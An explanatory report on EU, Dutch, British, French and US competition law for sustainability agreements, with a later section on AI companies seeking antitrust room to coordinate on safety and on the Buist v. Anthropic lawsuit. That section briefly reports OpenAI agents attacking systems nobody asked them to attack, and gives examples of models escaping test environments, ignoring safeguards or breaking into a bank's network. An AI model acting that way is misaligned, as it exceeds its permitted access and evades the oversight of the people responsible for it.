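The Commission's total leaves out its two pandemic letters and its opinion on French wine, which had a different legal basis.

Lawyers do not agree on what the Commission promises. The Dutch law firm Stibbe wrote in *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* (July 2023) that the Commission does not offer an assurance against fines as the ACM does, although the Commission's 2022 notice contains a limited one. The British CMA's promise goes furthest, because it also protects the companies' directors from disqualification.

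### Only the Commission can declare an agreement lawful

In December 2024 the ACM announced that a joint plan by asphalt producers to switch to lower-temperature production, which reduces carbon dioxide emissions, was consistent with the competition rules. This was an opinion, which EU law does not allow a national authority to turn into a binding decision.

This follows from the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 3 May 2011* (2011), known as Tele2 Polska. Poland's competition authority had investigated the telephone company Telekomunikacja Polska for abuse of a dominant position and found none. It issued a decision to that effect under Polish law but only closed the case under EU law. Another company, Tele2 Polska, challenged this, and Poland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what a national authority may decide.

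The court answered that only the Commission can find that conduct does not infringe EU competition law. A national authority that sees no infringement can decide only that it has no grounds for action. The court reasoned that a national finding of no infringement might prevent the Commission from later finding one, which would let a single lenient authority settle a case for the whole EU.

The case concerned Article 102, the ban on abusing a dominant position, but the court wrote that such national decisions would undermine the uniform application of Article 101 too. Mondaq's *EU antitrust proceedings and national competition authorities* adds that a decision of "no grounds for action" is not a ruling on the merits, so the Commission and other national authorities can still bring a case. The ACM's asphalt letter is less formal than such a decision, so the Commission could investigate the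 producers at any time, though it seems unlikely to spend resources on a plan the ACM found harmless.

### Relying on the ACM is no defence against a Commission fine

If the Commission investigated, the producers would probably argue that they had trusted the ACM. The Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in Schenker, summarised in its press release *Legal advice given by a law firm* (2013).

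Schenker and 30 other Austrian freight forwarders agreed on rates through an association they set up in 1994. In 1996 Austria's Cartel Court declared the association a "minor cartel" under Austrian law, and a specialist law firm also advised that it was legal. The Commission raided several freight forwarders in 2007, and the Austrian competition authority later brought its own case. A Vienna court held that the companies were not at fault, because they had relied on the Cartel Court and taken legal advice.

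The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that neither a lawyer's advice nor a national authority's decision protects a company from a fine if it has broken EU competition law. Under the principle of legitimate expectations, authorities must honour the expectations they create, but a company can invoke the principle only if the competent authority gave it precise assurances. National authorities have no power to declare conduct lawful under EU law, so they cannot create a legitimate expectation that it is. In addition, the Cartel Court had considered only Austrian law.

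Lawyers criticised the judgment. Sanchez-Graells (2013), in *CJEU gives blow to competition lawyers*, complained that expensive legal advice might now be "not worth the paper it is written on" and that companies might stop seeking it. European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013) called the judgment "the final nail in the coffin" for individual guidance by national authorities. That prediction was wrong. Several national authorities now offer such guidance, and they can because they mainly make promises about their own conduct.

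Even the ACM's promise not to fine is open to some doubt after Schenker. The court said that national authorities may find an infringement without fining the company only in strictly exceptional situations, and gave the example of a company whose help had been decisive in exposing a cartel. The asphalt producers would not fit that example. But the ACM gave a precise assurance about fines that it would itself impose, so the producers would have a decent argument from legitimate expectations. EU law also allows the ACM to avoid the problem by accepting commitments from the producers to change the agreement.

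The producers could also argue that they did not realize their agreement was anti-competitive. According to a passage that Sanchez-Graells quotes, a mistake about the law does not excuse a company that "could not be unaware of the anti-competitive nature" of its conduct. The freight forwarders can hardly claim ignorance, since they set rates together, but a court might well believe producers who agree to lower a production temperature after their national authority has told them that this is fine.

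### Damages can cost more than the fine

The asphalt producers probably face a more realistic threat from customers than from the Commission. A province that paid more to resurface its roads could sue, but it would have to prove that the agreement restricted competition and raised the price it paid. The producers could then defend themselves by proving that they meet the exemption conditions. The ACM's letter would be of limited help, because the ACM did not check the facts they supplied, and the judge may reach a different conclusion from the ACM's.

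In the British version of the detergent example, each of the four makers sells 9.5 million bottles a year at £4.20, so its turnover is £39.9 million if it sells nothing else. The CMA's assurance would protect each maker from a fine of up to 10% of turnover, or just under £4 million. If a court treats the whole 20p price increase as harm to buyers, each maker would also owe damages of £1.9 million for every year of the agreement. Total damages would exceed the maximum fine in the third year.

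A British judge could also apply a stricter test than the CMA. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) raised this risk in its response to the draft guidance and noted that the CMA had elsewhere indicated a narrower view of whose benefits count. The detergent agreement passes the climate test only because the CMA counts the benefits to all UK consumers, so a judge who counted only the benefits to the detergent's buyers would find it illegal.

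Clifford Chance added that publishing the details of a plan increases the risk of lawsuits. In the Netherlands, this would matter most for an agreement that the ACM tolerated even though it did not fully compensate buyers, because buyers could learn from the ACM's letter that they had lost out.

The schemes therefore protect companies best when an agreement hardly affects prices, which is also when companies have the least to fear. If an agreement makes a product noticeably more expensive, companies risk having to pay damages, and no authority can remove that risk. This gives them a good reason not to propose such an agreement.

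### Authorities in other countries

The ACM's promise gives companies less protection than they might expect if their agreement affects trade with other EU countries. EU rules then apply as well as Dutch ones, and the ACM noted a potential effect of this kind in its *Informal guidance for trade association for thrift stores*. If contract terms for Dutch thrift stores can affect trade between EU countries, so can an agreement on how to make asphalt. Builders usually lay asphalt hot, so it is not transported far, but a plant near the border may supply roads in Belgium, and the Belgian authority could then investigate.

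Authorities in the United States have been much more hostile to green agreements. *Proceed With Caution* (2026), written by the law firm Mayer Brown for Legal 500, advises chemicals and metals companies to be careful in the US with agreements on lower-temperature production that may raise costs across an industry. Its example is the asphalt plan, and it links to the ACM's favourable opinion. The asphalt producers run little risk in the US as long as their agreement concerns Dutch roads, but a multinational that copied it in its American plants would be taking a real risk.

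Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has argued that any collaboration between competitors that raises prices or reduces choice or output risks the harm that competition law exists to prevent. The FTC has acted on that view. De Brauw reports that, after an FTC investigation, truck makers including Daimler Truck, PACCAR and Volvo had to dismantle the Clean Truck Partnership in August 2025 and promise to avoid similar deals with regulators. Under the partnership, they had agreed with California's air regulator to follow its emissions rules and move to zero-emission vehicles.

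American courts may be more open to the companies' arguments. Texas and other states are suing the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming they coordinated through climate alliances to reduce coal output. According to the ICC, the court let the case continue in August 2025 but didn't treat the alleged coordination as automatically illegal, instead applying the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The ICC also notes that the US has no equivalent of the European opinions on sustainability agreements.

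De Brauw advises companies to limit an agreement to certain countries where necessary. That is easy for asphalt but much harder for a product that companies design once and sell everywhere.

### When the facts or the rules change

If the asphalt producers expected the new method to cost no more than the old one, but it raised prices by 8%, the ACM could reopen the case and ask them to adjust the agreement. They would also have to reassess it if two of them merged, or if a new law required lower temperatures and made the agreement unnecessary.

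Companies that ask early are more exposed to such changes, because the authority assesses an unfinished plan. In its letter on ship data, the ACM left the participants to judge whether they need further competition analysis as they develop and carry out the plan. The CMA's opinion on Landscape Enterprise Networks likewise covered only the framework. If companies wait until every detail is final, the opinion covers more, but by then they may have spent a lot of money on a plan that the authority rejects.

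An authority can also change its own rules. The ACM replaced its draft guidelines 16 months after using them to clear Shell and TotalEnergies' 15-year storage contracts. The change did little harm because the plan also passed the ordinary test. A plan that passed only under the drafts' more generous reading of the law would have lost its legal basis after those 16 months.

### Whether competition law really stops green projects

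Much of the evidence that competition law discourages green projects consists of statements by companies, their advisers and the authorities. For example, according to Law Society slides on the CMA's guidance, one expected benefit was that companies would go ahead with climate agreements previously "on-hold due to competition fears". Such statements are hard to check, because a company that dropped a project because it cost too much may prefer to blame the law. Surveys that ask companies why they dropped projects have the same weakness, and those paid for by law firms deserve extra caution because law firms earn money from advising on the legal risk.

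The CMA's record is a rough test of whether many climate agreements were on hold in October 2023. If they were, some of the companies should have approached the CMA once the guidance came out. Since then, the CMA has published opinions on one climate change agreement and one mixed agreement. WWF-UK had applied for the first while the guidance was still a draft, and the second, Landscape Enterprise Networks, was already operating. Neither is clearly a project that had been waiting for the guidance.

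The other schemes have also been used little. The ACM has averaged about three opinions a year since 2022. The Commission has issued two letters in the four years since it relaxed its conditions, and only the one for port operators was mainly about sustainability. These numbers understate demand, because they leave out companies that withdrew their request or settled the matter in a phone call. But they are not evidence of a large backlog of green projects that only needed an authority's approval.

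Most of the plans that did reach an authority were also fairly safe, as Wolters Kluwer noted of the ACM's early cases. Taylor's *CMA Guidance on Green Agreements only goes so far* quotes a competition lawyer who predicted that the British guidance "may not make much difference".

One explanation is that the law was never the main obstacle. Green agreements cost money and are difficult to negotiate, and the ACM's chairman has said that many plans end early. Companies with the riskiest plans may also stay away because an opinion would not protect them from damages claims or foreign authorities. The number of opinions doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be. Either way, making it easier to apply for an opinion would probably not bring in many agreements like the detergent makers'.

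### Companies that read the opinions but never ask

Defenders of the schemes can reply that counting opinions misses most of the benefit. The CMA says it published its WWF-UK opinion so that other businesses with similar plans could go ahead with greater confidence. If one opinion reassures 20 companies that never contact the CMA, a count of opinions leaves out the benefit to those companies.

Some opinions do contain advice that others can use. 3Keel, which runs Landscape Enterprise Networks, argued that paying farmers to look after soil and rivers had nothing to do with how the funding companies compete. Macfarlanes explain that the CMA disagreed because companies increasingly compete on their environmental record, which is a useful warning for any group that thinks its green project is separate from its business. The CMA also suggested safeguards, such as giving farmers a price range instead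 of a single guide price, and letting only employees outside day-to-day commercial work see sensitive information.

The ACM's record suggests that companies do not always consider a letter written for others to be enough guidance. In 2025 the ACM assessed three similar agreements on checking supply chains, covering natural stone in February, clothing in March and metals in November. The metal companies may have sought their own letter because they applied before the ACM published the earlier ones, or because they wanted the assurance against fines, which only a company that consults the ACM can get.

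It is also very hard to count companies that act on an opinion without telling anyone. The ACM's study of the garden centres' agreement measured what happened after one plan went ahead, but not whether other industries copied it. The argument that published opinions guide other companies is plausible, particularly for harmless agreements on data or reporting. It is weaker for agreements that raise prices to benefit the environment, because hardly any opinions on such agreements have been published.

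### Austria's exemption and France's open door

Austria amended its cartel statute in 2021 to treat consumers as receiving a fair share of an agreement's benefits if those benefits contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. Under this rule, the detergent makers could rely on the full value of cleaner rivers, not only the buyers' share.

Austrian courts have to apply the statute, so it also protects companies against damages claims under Austrian law, which no informal opinion can do. Clifford Chance wanted something similar in Britain, and urged the CMA to ask the government to clarify whose benefits count.

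The Austrian exemption is only national law, which was also the weakness of the freight forwarders' defence in Schenker. When an agreement may affect trade between EU countries, national authorities and courts that apply their own competition law to it must also apply Article 101. The exemption is therefore most useful for local agreements, such as one between bakeries in a single valley, and those are unlikely to do much for the climate.

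Use of Austria's exemption is hard to measure because companies can rely on it without asking or telling anyone, which means there is no list of cases. De Brauw also includes Austria among the countries whose authorities are willing to give guidance on individual plans.

France chose a scheme much closer to the British one. Since May 2024, companies, professional bodies and non-governmental organisations have been able to ask the French competition authority about projects with a sustainability objective. In Autorité de la concurrence's *Energy / Environment*, it lists five letters:

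- June 2024: a standard method for calculating the environmental footprint of animal feed.
- January 2025: a system for sharing the extra costs and risks of greener farming.
- October 2025: a platform for data on the carbon footprints of retailers' suppliers.
- February 2026: a standard deposit scheme for food packaging.
- March 2026: a voluntary charter for retailers that want to promote more sustainable products.

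The second comes closest to the detergent makers' problem, because it concerns who pays when a greener method costs more. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Sustainability* (2026), ADEME, the French state's environment and energy agency, made the last request, about a charter covering household electrical and electronic goods. The scheme therefore let a public agency apply without being a party to the agreement, which the Commission's notice would not have allowed.

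Between June 2024 and March 2026, the French authority issued these five letters, the ACM gave seven opinions, and the CMA and the Commission gave two each. The French scheme has therefore been used more than the larger CMA and Commission schemes, but it has not attracted many requests.

In 2026 the French authority began reviewing its scheme. It ran a public questionnaire until 31 July, treated the answers anonymously, and also invited responses from companies that had never asked for guidance. Those companies can explain whether they had no project, saw no legal problem, or thought that a letter would not protect them enough.

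## The AI companies' 2026 request for permission to coordinate on safety

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked the US government to let rival AI companies discuss safety without breaking competition law (called antitrust law in the US). Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had already made an illegal agreement. The AI companies have much the same problem as the detergent makers, but the United States has no special scheme for agreements that pursue a public goal.

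### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand and control. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

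His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Coordination within democracies.** The leading companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

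Anthropic promised to give evaluators access, which it could do without anyone's permission. Rivals that agree to limit progress, however, are agreeing to compete less. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the request, in which Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them. Officials would not have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

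A waiver for conversations is less than the plan seems to require. It would let the detergent makers discuss how much damage their ingredient does, but not agree to drop it. The AI companies could likewise compare their worries about a new model, but an agreement to delay it would need wider protection. They seem to have asked for that too. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic had earlier made a more modest proposal, closer to the European schemes, for regulators to publish guidance on which safety coordination existing law allows.

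### Who backed the request

The heads of the other three companies quickly agreed with Amodei in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably. In July, more than a thousand people at AI companies had already asked for a way to pace development.

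Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not think OpenAI had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the fullest case for legal protection. It argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from working together on safety, especially on a coordinated pause. It quotes a leading AI company that expects it would slow down or pause if other companies near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is another instance of the first-mover disadvantage.

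### Europe has no waiver to grant

Constantin said that the EU could not give Amodei what he wanted, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and offers competitors a soft safe harbour only for sustainability standards. She is right about the exemptions. Her claim about standards is a little too strong, since the Commission's guidelines are also lenient towards voluntary open technical standards, but a voluntary standard would do little to slow a company that wants to move faster than its competitors.

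According to her article's subheading, the European Commission has not granted this kind of clearance since 2004. That leaves out the Commission's guidance letters, although those are weaker than an exemption.

Amodei did not mention Europe, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to each company separately, so companies can carry them out without agreeing with each other. The duties also do not limit how fast a company may improve its models, and such a limit is the part of Amodei's plan that raises the competition problem. The four companies sell in Europe too, so a slowdown that an American waiver allowed could still infringe Article 101.

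### Buist v. Anthropic

The four customers filed Buist v. Anthropic PBC in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US ban on agreements between competitors that restrain trade.

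They argue that a subscription is worth less if the model behind it improves more slowly than it would under competition. They want an injunction and treble damages, meaning three times the loss. In a hypothetical case where a slowdown made each of 10 million subscriptions worth $1 less a month, the loss would be $120 million a year, and the companies would owe $360 million. European courts normally award only the loss itself.

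The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It claims that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). On this account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the replies were the acceptance. The confirmation came from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, three days after the essay.

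| Company | What its leaders said in public |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed on the need to pace; Lehane confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Google | Hassabis agreed with Amodei's proposals |
| SpaceXAI | Musk posted "Dario is right" |

The evidence against SpaceXAI looks thin, because a three-word post is more an opinion than a promise. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, though a lot depends on whether the three companies were working on something such as joint research on how to test a model or something such as a joint timetable for releasing it. The plaintiffs also sued only six days after the essay, which left hardly any time for a slowdown to make their subscriptions worse.

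The complaint also uses the request for a waiver against the companies. It presents Amodei's remarks about antitrust law as evidence that they knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent. Under the European schemes, by contrast, a company that asks first gets some assurance against fines. But no European authority protects companies that go ahead without waiting for an answer, as the plaintiffs say these companies did. A company that reads the complaint might still reasonably conclude that it should not raise legal doubts in a public essay.

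According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. There has been no sign of a ruling since September.

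### Why safety may be no defence in an American court

Stan notes that the complaint does not claim the companies' safety concerns are fake. It may not need to, because of the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States.

The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. When the government sued, the society replied that price competition would push engineers to do cheap and careless work, endangering the people who used their buildings and bridges. Without deciding whether this was true, the court held that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so companies and professions can't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

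American courts can still apply the rule of reason to many agreements, but they count only benefits to competition. If AI companies agreed on a common test for dangerous abilities and published the results, customers could compare models more easily, and a court could count that benefit. If the companies agreed to delay every new model because racing is dangerous, their defence would be much more like the engineers'.

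European law lets the detergent makers justify a restriction by pointing to cleaner rivers, at least to the extent that their buyers benefit. US law is stricter, and they would have to argue that the agreement made competition work better, for example by giving buyers a product they wanted and could not otherwise get.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects experts' answers to a question about AI safety agreements, one antitrust expert thought that the ruling in the engineers' case arguably prevents authorities from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. The expert added that authorities lack the expertise to do so anyway, and that if they accepted safety as a justification, they might also have to accept many other social and economic goals. The ruling concerned a ban on price competition, and no court has yet applied it to the AI companies'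 plans. But it is a serious obstacle to copying the European approach in the United States, because an agency that wanted to clear a slowdown on safety grounds would first have to explain why the ruling didn't prevent it from doing so.

### What officials said

Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, who has also criticised green agreements, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while they lobby for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic directly, and said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

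Ferguson's suspicion has some basis, since large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. But a company that sincerely thought the race was dangerous would also want both a law to slow everyone down and permission to coordinate until there was one, so the companies' real motive can't be inferred from the two requests.

Law360 reported a more specific charge from the Trump administration, that of "moat-digging". A moat is whatever protects a company from new competitors. The charge is much stronger against a slowdown that outsiders have to join than against one that only the four leading companies observe. Smaller companies could not catch up by moving faster if the leaders set limits that everyone had to obey, but they would gain on the leaders if the limits bound only those four.

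A senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

At the same event, the EU's top competition official took the view that competition between AI companies reduces risk, and also raised concerns about the need to regulate them. Competition can make AI safer if customers choose safer models, just as the Commission assumed that car makers would otherwise have competed to clean exhaust gas. Amodei partly agrees. He founded Anthropic to make AI companies compete on safety, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how rivals copied Anthropic's safety practices after job candidates told them they had chosen Anthropic because of those practices. But he does not think this is enough. Customers and recruits may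 reward a company for a more reliable model, but a customer who buys a faster one bears only a tiny part of the risk that it gets out of control. The official's remark is about competition in general, so it does not settle how the Commission would treat a particular agreement.

### Critics of the exemption

Dave Karpf accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, and it is similar to the one Don made to the Dutch coal deal.

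Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a structure for companies to discuss safety until the government takes the lead. The critics therefore disagree with Amodei more about who should set the terms of these discussions than about whether companies should have them.

### Guidance instead of an exemption

The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its experts whether an agreement to slow down or coordinate new AI capabilities for safety was ordinary cooperation or needed special protection. It published their answers on 17 November. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful.

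They had several reasons. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that restricted competition. Another expected Congress to write a single rule that would fit badly, and the expert who cited the engineers' case noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A few thought existing law was enough, and one of them wanted the government to regulate AI in advance because developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one respondent would have accepted an exemption. The Chamber chose the experts and gave no count of their answers, so this was not a survey of antitrust lawyers, but the group came from across the political spectrum and largely agreed.

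Some respondents suggested two existing tools, business review letters from the Department of Justice and advisory opinions from the FTC, which are the closest American equivalents to informal guidance in Europe. In a business review letter, the department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. One respondent asked for "prompt (!)" answers, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

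Another article in Lawfare proposes safe harbours in legislation. It says that even without a new law, the two agencies could renew their guidance and make clear that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason instead of treating it as automatically illegal. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

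A favourable letter, like a European opinion, would not have prevented private lawsuits, so the customers in Buist could still have sued for three times their loss. Only legislation could remove that risk. This is the best argument for an exemption, and the respondents who preferred guidance did not really answer it.

### From a waiver to legislation

In September, Amodei proposed as his second step that companies coordinate with the government's support. In his November essay, he proposed that governments and industry "work together to govern the pace of AI" and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

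The change matters for competition law because a company legally required to slow down does not need its rivals' promises, so there may be no agreement for a court to condemn. Legislation would also partly answer Karpf's objection, because elected politicians would set the limits, although the companies would no doubt lobby over the details. Meanwhile, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which it never needed a waiver to do.

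## Four AI safety agreements tested against the European rules

Even with an American waiver, AI companies would have to comply with European competition law. Hua and Belfield (2021) point out in *AI & Antitrust* that it applies to any foreign company with customers or activities in the EU. Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examined 14 ways for AI companies to cooperate. They concluded that none should raise serious competition concerns if the companies structure it carefully. But they wrote before the Commission fined the car makers over AdBlue, and two years before it published its chapter on sustainability agreements.

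To see how far their optimism still holds, take four hypothetical AI companies that together supply 80% of the most capable models sold in the EU. They are considering four agreements, which would probably fare as follows:

| Hypothetical agreement | Article 101 | Soft safe harbour | Exemption conditions | Fact that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reports of incidents and vulnerabilities | Probably no restriction | Not needed | Not needed | Whether reports reveal rivals' plans |
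| Use a common evaluation standard | Probably no restriction | Probably meets it | Not needed | Whether a bad result has agreed consequences |
| Bind each other to minimum safeguards before release | May restrict competition by effect | Depends on price and quality | Possible, with good evidence | How much worse the models become for legitimate users |
| Delay training or release together | Probably a restriction by object | Not available | Very hard to prove | How far the delay reduces the chance of a disaster |

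### Whether AI safety is a sustainability objective

An agreement to test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a dangerous virus could reasonably count as a sustainability agreement under the EU's broad definition. According to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, the definition comes from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include resilient infrastructure and early warning of health risks. The agreement would serve both goals.

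If safety alone were enough to make something a sustainability agreement, almost any industry could claim to have one, since brakes, toys and medicines have to be safe too. An authority would probably accept the safety argument for an agreement that addresses specific dangers to many people, and be more sceptical of one based on a general wish for slower progress.

In the EU, companies can rely on the exemption conditions, or ask the Commission for a guidance letter on any novel question, whether or not their agreement counts as a sustainability agreement. If it does, they also get access to the soft safe harbour, and the label may help them avoid having the agreement classified as a restriction by object.

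The British guidance does not help, because it covers only environmental aims. A six-month delay in training would mostly postpone emissions if the companies then trained the same model.

The Dutch Policy Rule uses the broad definition, but the ACM tolerates agreements that do not fully compensate buyers only when they concern environmental damage. The companies might have more success with the ACM's recent offer to consider agreements aimed at resilience, including security.

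The Commission also has a political reason to consider a request for guidance. On 16 September 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the leading AI companies to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reported. The Commission can consider whether a plan fits its priorities when deciding whether to issue a guidance letter, and this one apparently would. According to Constantin, nobody had asked the Commission for clearance when Amodei made his request in Washington. Political support is no defence under Article 101, however, because companies escape liability only if the state compels their conduct and leaves them no real choice.

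### Joint compliance with the AI Act

The ACM also promises not to act against agreements to comply with binding sustainability rules that the authorities have not fully implemented or do not fully enforce. The EU's AI Act might contain such rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper mainly about US law, notes that the duties in Article 55 of the Act raise the minimum level of safety in a coordinated way. Enforcement is only beginning, and in October 2026 Euronews described incidents at AI labs as the first test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

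Suppose the four companies agree on a common form for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. That would closely resemble the Dutch waste collectors' agreement, which helped customers do what the law already required of most of them.

An agreement on how much risk reduction is enough would fit the Dutch category less well. A pesticide ban specifies exactly what a grower must do, but a duty to reduce serious risks does not specify how far to reduce them. Companies that settle the level together are partly writing the rule themselves, and if they also agree to do no more than that, they are repeating what the car makers did. A joint delay would fit even less well, because the AI Act does not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

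The ACM's promise would bind only the ACM. These companies sell throughout the EU, so the Commission could take over the case.

### Sharing reports of incidents and vulnerabilities

Under the first agreement, each company reports incidents to an independent secretariat within three days. An incident might be a model that escapes from its test environment, or a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards. The secretariat passes on the technical cause and any known fix, but not customer names, prices or release dates. Any developer may join, and each decides alone how to respond.

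A shared database of faults should fall outside Article 101. As Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission’s Revised Horizontal Guidelines* explains, the Commission sees no problem in shared databases about suppliers' production processes if nobody has to buy from particular suppliers. A database of faults is similar, except that the companies are reporting on themselves, so they would also have to follow the guidelines' chapter on information exchange. The Commission substantially rewrote that chapter in 2023, with more attention to data sharing, according to A&O Shearman's *Revised EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements*.

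The main risk is that rivals could learn about unreleased products from a report. Suppose one company reports that a model it is still testing broke into a bank's network. Its rivals learn about the weakness, but also that the company has a model with much better hacking skills and may release it soon. Felstead mentions the same difficulty with giving competitors access to unreleased models. The Dutch clothing alliance deals with a similar problem by letting members keep a factory's location secret if disclosing it would reveal too much. The secretariat could likewise leave out which model was involved and how far along its development was. But it would have to keep some technical detail, because the warning would be useless to the other companies without it.

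The agreement would become riskier if the companies also shared the names of customers who misuse their models and all cut those customers off, because that would be a boycott. The ACM accepted the garden centres' boycott of growers who repeatedly broke the law, but the AI companies could avoid a boycott by deciding separately whom to serve.

Some AI companies already cooperate in this way. Felstead reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, which the forum announced in March 2025. He argues that fear of antitrust law discourages deeper cooperation, although he thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a court challenge. Much of his evidence for this fear comes from Anthropic's own statements to the US government, which have the same weakness as companies' claims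 that competition law stopped their green projects.

### A common evaluation standard

The second agreement commits the four companies to running the same tests for dangerous abilities before each release and publishing the results. A company may release a model whatever the result, and it may run other tests.

The companies would agree on how to measure safety but not on how safe their models should be. This is close to what the Commission's competition department accepted from the car makers, who could standardise the opening of the AdBlue tank but not coordinate its size. The agreement could even strengthen competition, because customers could compare models more easily and a company with a safer model could prove it.

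If an authority nevertheless saw a possible restriction of competition, the agreement would probably meet the conditions of the soft safe harbour. Assume the tests cost €2 million per model, each company releases five models a year, and the four companies have combined EU sales of €40 billion. The tests would then cost €40 million a year, or 0.1% of sales, so the agreement should meet the price condition despite the companies' 80% market share. For a start-up with sales of €20 million and one model a year, the same tests would cost 10% of sales, so it must remain free to sell models without them.

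The access requirement is harder to meet because every interested company must be able to use the standard, but the companies can't publish the test questions. A full set of questions about making a virus could help someone make one, and developers could train their models to pass. The companies could publish the method and give the questions to qualified testers on equal terms. They should also avoid recommending one testing company indefinitely. The CMA objected to such a recommendation in the builders' merchants case until the trade association promised to open it to regular competition.

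If AI safety is not a sustainability objective, the companies can rely on the guidelines' chapter on ordinary technical standards. This route has some support in the United States too, where one of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standard-setting organisation might be able to deal with safety under existing antitrust law.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something more limited in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead sees the restriction to public models as a possible shortcoming, because the tests could not reveal a danger before release. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but a rival doing the testing would learn a great deal about a future product. Using an independent tester would avoid this.

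### Binding minimum safeguards before release

Under the third agreement, no company may release a model until an outside evaluator confirms that the model refuses nearly all requests for help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Each company still sets its own prices and release dates, and may add stricter safeguards.

The soft safe harbour allows a binding minimum, but because the companies hold 80% of the market, they qualify only if the agreement does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The United States had a similar limit. Until December 2024, its guidelines offered "safety zones" to competitors with up to 20% of a market, and Felstead concedes that these would probably not help the leading AI companies.

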